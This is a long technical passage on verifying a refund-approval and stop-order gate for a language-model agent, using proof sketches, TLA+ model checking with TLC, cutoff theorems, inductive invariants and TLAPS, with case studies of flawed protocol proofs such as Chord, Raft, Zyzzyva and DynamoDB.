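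In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave analyzed the full protocol with Alloy, a modeling language whose tool searches small cases exhaustively. Zave drew seven properties from the designers' list of invariants, and none of them was an invariant of the original version. One counterexample starts with a ring of two members, in which each member's backup pointer leads back to that member. Two more computers join, one in each gap, and both fail before the old members have updated their backup pointers. Each old member falls back on its backup pointer and is left in a ring of its own, and the protocol never reconnects them.

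No published version of Chord was correct under its designers' own assumptions. In a review printed with the article, David Wetherall cautioned that this might matter little in practice, because working systems may have other ways of repairing a broken ring. Zave has since reported a correct version in *How to Make Chord Correct*.

The mistake in Raft is more like the one in the refund gate, because it starts from a true statement. Raft keeps identical logs on a group of servers and treats an entry as final once a majority has stored it. This is safe because any two majorities of the same group share a server. One of Raft's methods for changing the group adds or removes a single server at a time, so that any majority of the old group still shares a server with any majority of the new one.

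That is correct for one change after another under a single leader. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) shows how it fails with rival leaders. Each can derive a new group from the same old one, and a majority of one new group may share no server with a majority of the other, even though both overlap with every majority of the old group. Take four servers, A, B, C and D. The leader, A, starts to remove D and then loses contact. B wins an election and removes C, and the change becomes final once B and D have stored it. A returns, still working with the group A, B and C, and wins an election with the votes of A and C. Neither of them knows about B's change, so A can overwrite it even though it was supposed to be permanent.

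For a class project, Amos and Zhang (2015) extended Raft's formal specification to cover changes to cluster membership, as described in *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm*. Zhang found the fault by hand during that work. The repair adds one condition, that a new leader must get a majority to store an entry of its own before it changes the group.

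Zyzzyva, a protocol that lets servers agree on the order of requests even if some servers lie, failed because of a rule for choosing between pieces of evidence. With four servers, of which one may be faulty, a request becomes final when all four give the client the same response. There is also a slower route, in which the client collects three matching responses into a certificate and three servers acknowledge it. When the servers replace their leader, the new leader hears from three servers and has to preserve anything that might already be final. Zyzzyva's rule was to prefer a certificate to two matching reports. Abraham, Gueta and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, constructed a run in which this breaks the agreement:

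1. Server 1, which is faulty, is the leader. It sends request *a* to servers 2 and 3 but request *b* to server 4. A client assembles a certificate for *a*, which reaches only server 1.
2. Server 2 takes over. Servers 1 and 4 report *b*, so server 2 adopts *b*. All four servers respond to it, and *b* is final.
3. Server 3 takes over. Servers 3 and 4 report *b*, but server 1 produces its old certificate for *a*. Following the rule, server 3 adopts *a*. The servers undo *b* and make *a* final in its place.

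The rule depends on the type of evidence but not its age. Abraham and colleagues point out that this is harmless unless a leader sends conflicting messages, so the fault is easy to miss when thinking about normal operation. *Twins* (2020) later reproduced the violation with a testing tool.

### DynamoDB

Amazon's experience with DynamoDB allows a more direct comparison, because one engineer tried testing, informal proof and model checking on the same design. DynamoDB is a database service, launched in January 2012, that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tim Rath tried to make sure that the mechanisms he had designed for copying data and surviving failures were correct.

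Rath first tested the code on a simulated network that could lose, duplicate and reorder messages. Amazon also ran the system under heavy load for long periods on real hardware. To check the design itself, Rath wrote detailed informal proofs, which revealed several bugs in early versions. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a 939-line specification in a couple of weeks. The TLC model checker searched it on a cluster of ten machines.

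A small but complicated part of the algorithm passed TLC's checks, but in the broader algorithm TLC found a bug that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order amid other work. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews, testing and the informal proofs had all missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more work of those kinds would not have found it. The later version of the article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, adds that TLC later found two bugs in other algorithms, both serious. This matches the total of three that Newcombe and colleagues list for DynamoDB.

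An author who goes through the steps one by one does not have to imagine a sequence of 35 events, but does need an invariant strong enough for the argument to hold at every step. The author also has to examine each case honestly, including those that look obvious, and a design as large as DynamoDB has a great many of those.

### What a sketch is good for

These cases show how informal arguments fail, but not how often. Engineers write about the protocols whose proofs failed, and nobody counts the sketches that later checks confirmed. In the EV6 case, though, more than two person-years of work on a very complicated protocol found only one small bug. Most of the failures also come from algorithms that must tolerate crashes or false messages from servers, and such algorithms are harder to reason about than a single refund gate.

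A sketch is worth writing even when a model checker is available, because it needs no bound on the number of requests and because a search that finds no violation doesn't show why the rule holds. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a good invariant as one that "captures the fundamental reason the system works", and an engineer who knows that reason can usually tell which later changes would be dangerous.

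Writing the argument down also exposes errors, as Rath's early proofs did. For the refund gate, a few minutes spent trying to fill in line 2.2.2 reveals the flaw. This advantage shrinks as designs grow. Rath came to think that writing and checking the TLA+ specifications had been faster and more reliable than writing the informal proofs. So a short sketch takes little work, but a detailed informal proof of a complicated protocol may take more work than a specification that a machine can search.

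### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that only informal proof can earn people's trust. They pointed out that mathematicians hardly ever write the complete formal deductions that logic textbooks describe. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it in their own words, generalize it and use it elsewhere. Even this process can fail to expose an error. The paper describes an American and a Japanese group of topologists who reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither proof could be discredited. A third group's proof eventually shifted the weight of evidence towards the American result.

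They argued that formal verifications of programs cannot go through this process because the verifications are long, shallow and dull: "Nobody is ever going to read it." They added that translating an informal requirement into a formal specification must itself be an informal step, and that real programs change too often for anyone to keep verifying them. They did not object to informal proofs of algorithms, which people had been reading and discussing since long before computers existed. Their essay therefore supports proof sketches, as long as colleagues read them.

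*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) published the replies that November. Many correspondents were delighted. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful, and thought that the costly errors were in specifications. Lamport replied that a program without a demonstration of its correctness is only a conjecture. He wanted the journal to require authors to convince readers that their programs were correct, by the ordinary human standards of mathematics, not just supply test cases. A third correspondent, defending verification, agreed that no proof can show that a specification is what users want, but said that this is no reason to leave out the part that can be proved. The correspondent added that people also trust the machine code a compiler produces without reading it.

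In a later comment on the *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport said De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations, but he objected to the choice they offered between engineering with no verification and naive faith in verification.

Rushby and von Henke (1989), in *Formal Verification of the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, borrowed the phrase "social process" to say that, as far as they knew, peer scrutiny had not caught the flaws in the original clock-synchronization proof, although the paper was unusually precise. Human readers also mattered for the machine-checked version. Bill Young, who repeated the verification with a different prover, pointed out that Rushby and von Henke's definition of a good clock, which their prover had accepted, was impossible to satisfy if the clocks were perfect. Rushby and von Henke wanted proofs that could convince a human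 reviewer, rather than "a mere grunt of assent" from a machine.

Writing formal proofs is tedious, but this matters less now that language models can do much of it. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, notes that coding agents can be quite adept at proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Matsakis still asks who will write the statement to be proved, a difficulty much like the one De Millo and colleagues raised. Some requirements, such as displaying a warning prominently, cannot be stated formally, and even when a proof is possible, a developer may not want to wait for it.

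### Keeping a sketch up to date

A finished sketch can also become wrong when someone changes the design. Akhiani and colleagues had to track by hand which parts of their EV6 proofs needed rechecking after a change. In October 2026, Matsakis, who works on software at Amazon, described a way to automate this. When a coding agent decides that a program meets some requirement, it writes an evidence file with its reasons and a list of the inputs it relied on, such as particular functions and tests. Automatic checks run whenever the code changes to confirm that the file exists and that the listed inputs are still accurate. If an input has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its reasoning.

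These checks take few resources to run and always give the same result for the same input, but they cannot establish whether the reasons are good. Matsakis therefore suggests having other agents reread old files even when nothing has changed, in the hope that they will notice what the first agent missed. Habeas Codicem, a small tool that Matsakis wrote partly as an experiment, applies the method to requirements in a project's documentation. It also instructs the agent to ask a person before editing a requirement.

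The refund gate's engineers could store their argument for `NeverLate` in the same way, listing the code for checking and paying as its inputs. If someone later rewrote the payment code, the check would fail and the engineers would review the argument again. However, the faulty argument for Design 1 would pass as long as nobody changed those two pieces of code. It might pass even after a change to the code that handles stop orders, because an author who overlooked the `Halt` step would probably leave that code off the list of inputs. The engineers can guard against this by listing the code behind every step of the state machine, including steps that seem irrelevant to the argument, but they would then have to review the argument more often.

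## Model checking the design with TLA+ and TLC

The structured proof of `NeverLate` failed at line 2.2.2, the claim that the gate is never halted while a request is in the phase "checked". Given a particular set of requests, the model checker TLC can print a run in which that claim is false.

TLC grew out of work on Compaq's EV6 protocol. If a proposed invariant is too strong, meaning that some reachable state violates it, the person writing the proof must find and fix every part that relied on it. Akhiani and colleagues wanted a program that would expose such mistakes before anyone began the proof. Existing model checkers accepted only primitive languages, so Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999) presented TLC in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*. TLC can check specifications that engineers write for other purposes, but in early tests it took between two and ten times as long as Murϕ, a checker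 that compiles its models.

### How the search works

TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed, and a "seen" set that records every state found so far. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the search goes like this:

1. Compute every starting state that `Init` allows, test the invariant on each, and put them all in the queue and the seen set.
2. Remove the state at the front of the queue.
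3. Compute every state that one step of `Next` can produce from it. If there are none, report a deadlock and stop.
4. Look up each of these successors in the seen set. If a successor is already there, discard it. Otherwise test the invariant on it. If the invariant fails, report the violation and stop. If it holds, add the successor to the seen set and to the end of the queue.
5. Return to point 2, and finish when the queue is empty.

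TLC adds new states to the end of the queue, so it examines every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. Because of this breadth-first order, no run shorter than the one TLC prints leads to a violation. This is guaranteed only when TLC uses a single thread, because multiple threads can process states slightly out of order.

To save space, TLC doesn't keep whole states in the seen set. It stores a 64-bit number computed from each state, called its *fingerprint*, with a pointer to the fingerprint of the state before it. To print a counterexample, TLC follows the pointers back to a starting state, which gives a list of fingerprints. It then runs the model forward again, choosing at each step a successor whose fingerprint is next on the list.

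### The counterexample to Design 1

To check Design 1 with one request, the engineers write a short configuration file:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Requests = {r1}
INVARIANT NeverLate
CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE
```

With one request there are 20 conceivable states, and the gate can reach 11 of them:

| Steps from the start | States that first appear there |
|---|---|
| 0 | idle |
| 1 | pending; idle and halted |
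| 2 | approved; pending and halted |
| 3 | checked; approved and halted |
| 4 | done; checked and halted |
| 5 | done and halted, paid in time; done and halted, paid late |

The last state in the table violates `NeverLate`. TLC reports it with this run:

| Step | `phase` | `halted` | `late` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | idle | FALSE | FALSE |
| Propose | pending | FALSE | FALSE |
| Approve | approved | FALSE | FALSE |
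| Check | checked | FALSE | FALSE |
| Halt | checked | TRUE | FALSE |
| Pay | done | TRUE | TRUE |

The state after `Halt` is the one that line 2.2.2 declares impossible.

TLC checks for deadlocks by default, and on Design 1 it would stop at one before it reached the late payment. After Propose, Approve and Halt, no further step is possible, because the gate can't check the approved request and there is already a stop order. (TLC may print these three steps in another order, since a stop order commutes with proposals and approvals.) The engineers want a halted gate to stay in this state, so the last line of the configuration file switches the deadlock check off.

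Turning off the deadlock check also hides unwanted deadlocks. A more careful method is to leave the check on and add a step to `Next` that is possible only when the gate is halted and changes nothing. A halted gate then always has itself as a successor, while TLC still reports a gate that gets stuck without a stop order.

### Two repairs

In Design 2, a stop order has to wait while any request is in the phase "checked". Only the definition of `Halt` changes:

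```
Halt == /\ ~halted
        /\ \A r \in Requests : phase[r] # "checked"
        /\ halted' = TRUE
        /\ UNCHANGED <<phase, late>>
```

The new line means that no request is in the "checked" phase. With one request, TLC now finds nine reachable states and no violation. Five of the states, one for each phase, have no stop order, and the other four have one.

This makes stopping slower. If the payment provider takes 90 seconds to reply, the supervisor's order can wait 90 seconds, and if the provider never replies, the gate never halts. In a busy shop, new requests may also keep entering the phase "checked" and leave no gap for the stop order. The engineers could split the order in two, so that the supervisor's click immediately blocks new checks and the gate halts when the payments already under way have finished. New requests could then no longer prolong the wait, but a payment that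 hangs would still need a time limit, and when the time runs out it may be unclear whether the provider has paid. Whichever version they build, the supervisor's screen should not show "stopped" until `Halt` has happened.

Design 3 merges `Check` and `Pay` into one step:

```
CheckAndPay(r) == /\ phase[r] = "approved"
                  /\ ~halted
                  /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
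                  /\ late' = (late \/ halted)
                  /\ UNCHANGED halted
```

Without the phase "checked", four phases remain. Each can occur with or without a stop order, so there are eight reachable states. `NeverLate` holds, and a supervisor can give a stop order at any moment.

The same merging of steps hides races in other models, so the result applies to the code only if the code makes the step indivisible. That is difficult here, because the payment happens on another company's computers and a transaction in the shop's database cannot include it. The gate could hold a lock from the check until the provider replies, but the stop order would then have to wait for the lock, which would bring back the delay of Design 2. Alternatively, the engineers could count a refund as paid once the gate has recorded an irrevocable instruction in its own database, in the same transaction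 that reads the stop flag. `NeverLate` would then cover only instructions, and the money might still move after a stop order.

Design 2 also relies on indivisible steps. `Halt` must look at all the requests and set the flag in one step, and `Check` must read the flag and record the result in one step. But these steps touch only the gate's own records, so a lock held for a few milliseconds is enough. Design 2 is probably easier for most teams to build correctly.

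### How the number of states grows

With $N$ requests, Design 2 has $5^N + 4^N$ reachable states. Before a stop order, each request can be in any of five phases. After a stop order, each request can be in any of four, because none is in the phase "checked".

Many of these states differ only in which request is which. If one request is approved and another is pending, it makes no difference to `NeverLate` which of them came from which customer. TLC can use this symmetry if the modeler declares the requests interchangeable, and it then keeps one representative of each group of equivalent states. All that distinguishes the groups is the number of requests in each phase and whether there is a stop order, so their number is

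$$\binom{N+4}{4} + \binom{N+3}{3}$$

| Requests | States of Design 2 | With interchangeable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 189 | 55 |
| 10 | 10,814,201 | 1,287 |
| 20 | about 96 trillion | 12,397 |

For ten requests, the saving is a factor of about 8,400. This is less than the 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten requests because swapping two requests in the same phase doesn't change the state. Finding a state's representative can itself take a long time with so many arrangements, so a modeler may do better to rewrite the model to store only the number of requests in each phase.

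The symmetry declaration is valid only if the model and the invariant treat all requests alike. A rule that request 1 goes first would make it invalid. When checking liveness properties with symmetry on, TLC can miss real violations or report false ones, so engineers normally check those properties with symmetry off.

The states of real protocols are far less regular than those of the refund gate. The Compaq team limited its model of the protocol for the EV7, the chip after the EV6, to one cache line, two data values and two or three processors. Akhiani and colleagues report that this still left 6 to 12 million reachable states and that a complete run took between three days and a week. TLC had no symmetry option yet, so they added about 15 lines to the specification, which removed about half the states. Later in 1999, Yu and colleagues could check about 12 million states of the protocol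 in seven and a half hours.

Computers are much faster now, but exponential growth soon outweighs the gain. If checking a model with ten requests takes a minute, checking one with eleven takes about five minutes, and one with fifteen takes about two days. TLC can spread the work over several computers and move data to disk when memory runs out, but *TLC Model Checker*, an overview of the program's design, warns that the search slows sharply once the fingerprints no longer fit in memory. When a model is too large to search completely, TLC can check randomly chosen runs instead. This sometimes finds a mistake, but it is a poor way to find one that depends on a rare order of events.

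### What a pass means

A complete TLC search of Design 2 with three requests tests `NeverLate` on all 189 reachable states. The result covers three-request runs of any length, since longer runs can only revisit those states, but it does not cover runs with a fourth request.

There is also a small chance that TLC missed a state. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC discards the one it finds later without testing the invariant on it or computing its successors. A collision can therefore hide a violation, but it can't make TLC report one that doesn't exist.

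TLC prints an estimate of this risk after each complete search. Markus Kuppe, a developer of TLC, explained it in reply to a question from McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, a thread on the TLA+ mailing list. If TLC generated $g$ states in total, of which $d$ were distinct, the estimate is

$$\frac{d\,(g-d)}{2^{64}}$$

The difference $g-d$ is the number of times TLC discarded a state because its fingerprint was already in the set, and each time there were at most $d$ stored fingerprints that it could have matched by accident. Design 2 with ten requests and no symmetry has $d = 10{,}814{,}201$. Counting the starting state and every possible step from every reachable state gives $g = 84{,}416{,}457$. The estimate is therefore

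$$\frac{10{,}814{,}201 \times 73{,}602{,}256}{2^{64}} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000.

TLC labels this figure "optimistic" because the formula assumes that fingerprints behave like random numbers, so TLC also prints an estimate based on the distance between the two closest fingerprints. For the refund gate, though, the formula overstates the risk in one respect, because most of the discarded states really were repeats and revisiting a state creates no new chance of a collision. Siegfried's *Collision probability of TLC state computation* counts only distinct states and finds that about 609 million of them give a 1% chance of a collision. By that method, the risk for ten requests is about 1 in 315,000, but at six billion distinct states a collision is more likely than not.

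Even then, a collision matters only if the discarded state violates the invariant or is the only way to reach one that does. Kuppe advises anyone still worried to run the search again with a different fingerprint function, since the same two states are very unlikely to collide twice. For most models of control systems, the bound is a much more serious limitation than collisions.

### A bug that one request cannot show

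Suppose the engineers simplify the gate so that one approval serves the whole session, much as some products approve a tool once and for all. The model also records which requests the clerk actually approved:

```
Approve(r) == /\ phase[r] = "pending"
              /\ sessionApproved' = TRUE
              /\ approved' = approved \cup {r}
              /\ UNCHANGED phase

Pay(r) == /\ phase[r] = "pending"
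          /\ sessionApproved
          /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
          /\ UNCHANGED <<sessionApproved, approved>>

PaidWasApproved == \A r \in Requests :
                     phase[r] = "done" => r \in approved
```

Here `\cup {r}` adds `r` to the set of approved requests. The example omits stop orders for brevity. The invariant is that every paid request was approved.

With one request, TLC finds no violation, because the only approval that can set the flag is the approval of that same request. With two requests, the invariant fails after four steps:

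1. The language model proposes refund 1.
2. The clerk approves refund 1.
3. The language model proposes refund 2.
4. The gate pays refund 2, which the clerk has not approved.

If an engineer had checked only one request, TLC would have reported no errors, even though the gate pays any refund after the first approval. Raising the bound to two requests exposes the mistake, but the one-request result doesn't show how high to set the bound, and a different mistake might need five.

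### When small models are enough

Many engineers rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, the claim that small examples are enough to demonstrate most bugs. *Alloy*, an introduction to the Alloy modeling language, gives this as the reason for searching all small cases instead of a sample of large ones. It reports support from many case studies in which analysts tried models of several sizes and found afterwards that a small size would have exposed every bug they had discovered.

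This evidence has a gap, since the list would not include a bug that appears only at sizes larger than those they tried. The Compaq projects provide a rough independent test, with mixed results. After removing the simplest errors from the EV7 specification, Akhiani and colleagues found about 66 more, and TLC caught about 90% of them using configurations of two or three processors. More than half were minor slips such as typing mistakes, and most of the rest came from translating informal documents into TLA+. Only two were errors in the chip's design.

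People found the remaining errors by reading. One of them appears only in configurations with too many states to search. The EV6 bug needed four processors, so checking a model with two or three could not have found it.

The hypothesis concerns the number of objects in the model, not the length of the run. TLC places no limit on length, so it could find a 35-step failure in DynamoDB. For an agent control system, a sensible minimum is two of each object that could be confused with another of the same kind, such as requests, approvers and sessions. Three is better where the rules involve a majority or a chain of delegation.

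For some kinds of system, a theorem gives a *cutoff*, which is a size $c$ such that the property holds at size $c$ exactly when it holds at every larger size. In *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, Jacobs and Sakr study systems with any number of identical participants plus one that may be different. Each participant has a fixed list of local states, and some of its steps have a condition on the local states of the others. If every condition has the form "every other participant is in one of these states", and a participant in its initial state never blocks anyone, then a property about $k$ of the identical participants has a cutoff of $k + 1$.

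Design 2 fits this description once `late` is left out. The gate is the participant that differs, and its local states are "running" and "halted". The requests are the identical participants. `Check` requires that no other participant is in the state "halted", and `Halt` requires that none is in the state "checked". Line 2.2.2 is a claim about the gate and one request at a time, so $k = 1$ and the cutoff is two. With two requests, Design 2 has only 41 states. Searching them establishes line 2.2.2, and with it `NeverLate`, for any number of requests.

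In this example, if a run with a thousand requests has one request in the phase "checked" while the gate is halted, deleting every step of the other 999 leaves the same violation with a single request, which TLC would have found. The remaining steps are still possible because the conditions only require that no request is in a certain state, and removing requests can't make such a condition false.

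The session flag behaves differently because its condition is that at least one request has an approval. Deleting requests can delete the one that satisfied the condition, so a violation that occurs with two requests may not occur with one. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives a cutoff equal to the number of local states plus two for systems that use only conditions of this "some other" form. That would be seven for a participant with five local states. Jacobs and Sakr found smaller cutoffs in many cases by counting the different conditions instead of the states.

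A gate with both a session flag and a stop order mixes the two forms, so neither theorem applies to it. Checking such mixtures at every size is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it correctly in all cases.

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can take a description of a system for each size $N$ and always decide whether a property holds at all sizes, even though each system is finite and a model checker could search it.

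Bloem and colleagues outline the usual way to prove such results. A two-counter machine can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. A system of $n + 1$ small processes can imitate the machine's first $n$ steps. One process follows the machine's program, and the other $n$ together store the values of the counters, which cannot exceed $n$ in that time. The property "the imitated machine has not halted" then holds at every size exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm for checking all sizes would therefore solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which no algorithm can do.

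Small differences in design can determine whether the general problem is decidable. If agents in a ring take turns by passing a token that carries no data, Bloem and colleagues give cutoffs between two and five, depending on the property. If the token can carry a value, the general problem becomes undecidable. If one process can broadcast a message that all the others receive at the same instant, safety properties are decidable but liveness properties are not. A stop order sent to every agent resembles such a broadcast, although real messages do not all arrive at once.

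The theorem rules out a method that works for every design, but particular designs can still be analyzed. *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems (a survey)* notes that a combination of methods can often reduce a system of any size to a finite one that a program can check. An engineer can also look for an inductive invariant and prove it for all $N$ without a cutoff theorem.

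### Choosing a model checker

TLC is a reasonable default for a design like the refund gate, but other tools suit other questions better.

| Tool | How it works | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| TLC | Visits every reachable state of a TLA+ model | Can a payment follow a stop order? |
| Apalache | Turns runs of a TLA+ model, up to a chosen length, into constraints for a solver | Does the gate always pay the approved amount, whatever the amount is? |
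| SPIN | Searches the states of processes that exchange messages | Does a stop message eventually reach every one of several gates? |
| Alloy | Searches all structures up to a chosen size with a solver | Can a chain of delegations let someone approve their own request? |
| P | Runs state machines that exchange messages, in many different orders | Does the gate cope when the provider's reply arrives after a time limit? |
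| PRISM | Calculates probabilities over all runs | How likely is a stop order to wait longer than a minute? |

Apalache reads the same language as TLC, so the engineers can use both on one model. *TLA+ model checking made symbolic* (2019) introduced it as the first symbolic model checker for TLA+, meaning that it represents many states together as a formula instead of listing them. Giving each of two requests 100 possible amounts multiplies TLC's work by up to 10,000, while Apalache can leave each amount as an unknown number for the solver. Apalache still needs a fixed number of requests, and its ordinary search stops after a chosen number of steps, so a pass at ten steps would not rule out a failure that takes longer to appear, like DynamoDB's.

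Like TLC, SPIN visits states one at a time, but its language, Promela, looks more like a programming language than TLA+ does. It suits engineers who think of their system as several processes with channels between them. *Alloy* says model checkers of this type are good at finding subtle synchronization bugs that only appear in long runs, but weaker when the difficulty is in the structure of the data. For example, to check whether one user can reach another through a chain of links, an engineer using SPIN would typically have to write the search by hand.

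Alloy has an operator for such chains. It can also vary the starting arrangement, which matters because $n$ people can delegate to one another in $2^{n \times n}$ ways, or about 33 million for five people. Five relations of that size have roughly $10^{37}$ combinations. Alloy translates the question into a logical formula over true-or-false variables rather than listing every combination. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true and can usually rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

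P is closest to ordinary programming. Engineers write the components as state machines that react to messages, and P's checker runs them under many different schedules. It usually tests only a sample of the possible schedules, so a pass is weaker evidence than a completed TLC search of the same design. But sampling lets it check models detailed enough to resemble the real services.

PRISM can calculate probabilities, which the others cannot express. Suppose one payment in a thousand hangs, independently of the rest, and ten requests are in the phase "checked" when the supervisor gives a stop order under Design 2. The chance that at least one of them blocks the order is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. PRISM does such calculations for models too complicated to work out by hand. It can also leave the language model's choices open and compute the highest probability that any pattern of proposals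 could produce, so the engineers don't need to estimate how the language model behaves. They do need to estimate how often the payment provider's payments hang, and the accuracy of the result depends on that estimate.

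## Proving the invariant for every number of requests

The cutoff theorem extends the check of Design 2 to any number of requests, but only because every condition in that design has the right form. Induction over the steps, which the proof sketches use, does not require conditions of a particular form. However, the invariant that the engineers want to prove is often too weak for the induction to work, even when the design is correct, and someone then has to find a stronger one.

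### A true claim that induction cannot prove

TLC found no violation of `NeverLate` in Design 2. To prove the claim by induction, the engineers assume that `late` is false before a step and try to show that it is false afterwards. Only `Pay` can change `late`, so only `Pay` matters. Suppose there is one request, and it is in this state:

| | `phase` | `halted` | `late` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before `Pay` | checked | TRUE | FALSE |
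| After `Pay` | done | TRUE | TRUE |

Before the step `late` is false, as the induction assumes. `Pay` is possible, and it makes `late` true, so the induction fails.

Design 2 can never be in the state "checked, halted, not late", because a stop order waits until no request is in the checked state, and a halted gate checks no new requests. But the induction assumes only that `late` is false before the step, so it must still cover this state. `NeverLate` is therefore an invariant of Design 2 but not an *inductive invariant*, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whether or not the state before the step is reachable.

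With one request, `late` is false in ten conceivable states. Nine are reachable, and the tenth breaks the induction. With ten requests, `late` is false in about 19.5 million states, of which about 8.7 million are unreachable. In each of these unreachable states, the gate is halted while some request is checked, so a `Pay` step could break `NeverLate`.

A step like the one in the table is a *counterexample to induction*. Unlike the counterexamples that TLC prints, it doesn't begin in a starting state, so an engineer who gets one has to check whether the system can reach the step's first state, as Design 1 can.

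Design 3 avoids this difficulty because `NeverLate` is inductive there as it stands. The `CheckAndPay` step is possible only when there is no stop order, so if `late` was false before the step, it is still false afterwards.

### The strengthened invariant

The proof for Design 2 needs the fact that was missing at line 2.2.2 of the structured proof, so the engineers add it to the claim:

```
Inv == /\ ~late
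       /\ halted => \A r \in Requests : phase[r] # "checked"
```

In words, `late` is false, and no request is checked while the gate is halted. This stronger claim is easier to prove because the engineers can also assume it before each step.

At the start, `late` and `halted` are both false, so `Inv` is true. Now suppose that `Inv` is true before a step:

- `Propose(r)` moves a request from idle to pending. It puts nothing in the phase "checked" and leaves `halted` and `late` unchanged, so `Inv` is still true.
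- `Approve(r)` moves a request from pending to approved, and `Inv` is still true for the same reason.
- `Check(r)` does put a request in the phase "checked", but it is possible only when the gate is not halted, and it doesn't halt the gate.
- `Pay(r)` is possible only when `r` is checked. Since `Inv` was true before the step, the gate is not halted, so `late` stays false.
- `Halt` is possible only when no request is checked, and it changes no phases. Afterwards the gate is halted and there is still no checked request.

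`Inv` is therefore true in every reachable state, and `NeverLate` follows from it. The argument never uses the number of requests, so **in Design 2 the gate never pays a refund after a stop order has taken effect, whether there are three requests or three million.**

For Design 2, `Inv` is true in exactly the reachable states. The reachable states of larger protocols can rarely be described so simply. An inductive invariant may also be true in many unreachable states, as long as no step leads from them to a state where it is false.

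### Testing a candidate by machine

Once somebody has proposed an invariant, a program can do the case analysis, usually an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be met at once. Engineers ask it for a state in which `Inv` is true and a step from that state that makes `Inv` false. If no values meet these constraints, every step preserves `Inv`. If some do, the solver returns them as a counterexample to induction. The engineers use two simpler queries to check that `Inv` is true at the start and that it implies `NeverLate`.

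For a TLA+ model, Apalache can send these queries to a solver. The engineer uses `Inv` in place of `Init` and checks runs of a single step. If the queries pass, the invariant holds by induction for runs of any length, whereas Apalache's ordinary search covers runs only up to a set number of steps. The result still applies only to a fixed number of requests.

Checking Design 2 with two requests is enough, by the reasoning behind the cutoff. A step that made `Inv` false would involve at most two requests: the one that takes the step and one that is checked while the gate is halted.

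Solvers can use the same idea automatically. If the formulas belong to a fragment of logic called EPR, any counterexample has a small version, so the solver can always reach an answer, even when the number of requests is unlimited. Ivy, a tool for verifying protocols, encourages users to stay within such fragments. A condition such as "for every request there is a later one" can take a model outside them, and the solver may then run forever or give up. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that the restrictions rule out common ways of writing TLA+ and can distort the natural structure of a protocol.

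Before any of this, it is worth using TLC to check `Inv` as an ordinary invariant with two or three requests, because TLC was originally meant to find invariants that are too strong.

### The proof in TLAPS

In TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, the argument for Design 2 takes about this form:

```
TypeOK == /\ phase \in [Requests -> {"idle", "pending",
                          "approved", "checked", "done"}]
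          /\ halted \in BOOLEAN
          /\ late \in BOOLEAN

IndInv == TypeOK /\ Inv

THEOREM Spec => []NeverLate
<1>1. Init => IndInv
      BY DEF Init, IndInv, TypeOK, Inv
<1>2. IndInv /\ [Next]_<<phase, halted, late>> => IndInv'
      BY DEF IndInv, TypeOK, Inv, Next,
             Propose, Approve, Check, Pay, Halt
<1>3. IndInv => NeverLate
      BY DEF IndInv, Inv, NeverLate
<1>4. QED
      BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
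```

The hand argument left `TypeOK` implicit. TLA+ variables have no types, so without that condition the induction would have to cover states in which `phase` is the number 7. Claim `<1>1` covers the initial state, `<1>2` covers the system's steps, and `<1>3` covers the conclusion. The last line combines them, using a procedure for temporal logic (`PTL`) to extend the result from single steps to whole runs. The module doesn't fix the size of `Requests`, so the proof holds for any number of requests.

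The layout comes from Lamport's structured proofs on paper, but here a program checks every line. Zhou and Tripakis (2025) explain in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* that TLAPS translates each claim for other provers, such as the SMT solver Z3, Zenon and Isabelle. If these provers can't establish a claim directly, the person writing the proof breaks it into smaller ones. In a larger protocol, `<1>2` would have a separate proof for each kind of step, and some of those proofs would need several levels of their own.

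### What each tool leaves on trust

Tools that check proofs differ in how much software has to be correct for the result to be reliable.

| Tools | What does the checking | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apalache | An SMT solver, for a chosen number of requests | The solver, the translation into constraints, and the claim that other sizes behave alike |
| Ivy and Dafny | Mainly an SMT solver, with no bound on the number of objects | The solver, the translation, and any facts the user told the tool to assume |
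| TLAPS | Several provers, each for the claims it can handle | The translation, whichever prover accepted each claim, and any axioms |
| Lean, Rocq and Isabelle | A small program, the kernel, that checks every inference | The kernel and the axioms |

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write conditions next to their code, and the verifier tries to show that the code always meets them. The solver finds most of the proof automatically, which is convenient but makes the result fragile. According to a presentation on the Lean website (2026), when Microsoft used the Z3 solver to verify whole programs, small edits to the code could break the proofs. Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started Lean in 2013 to combine automated proving with proofs that people construct interactively.

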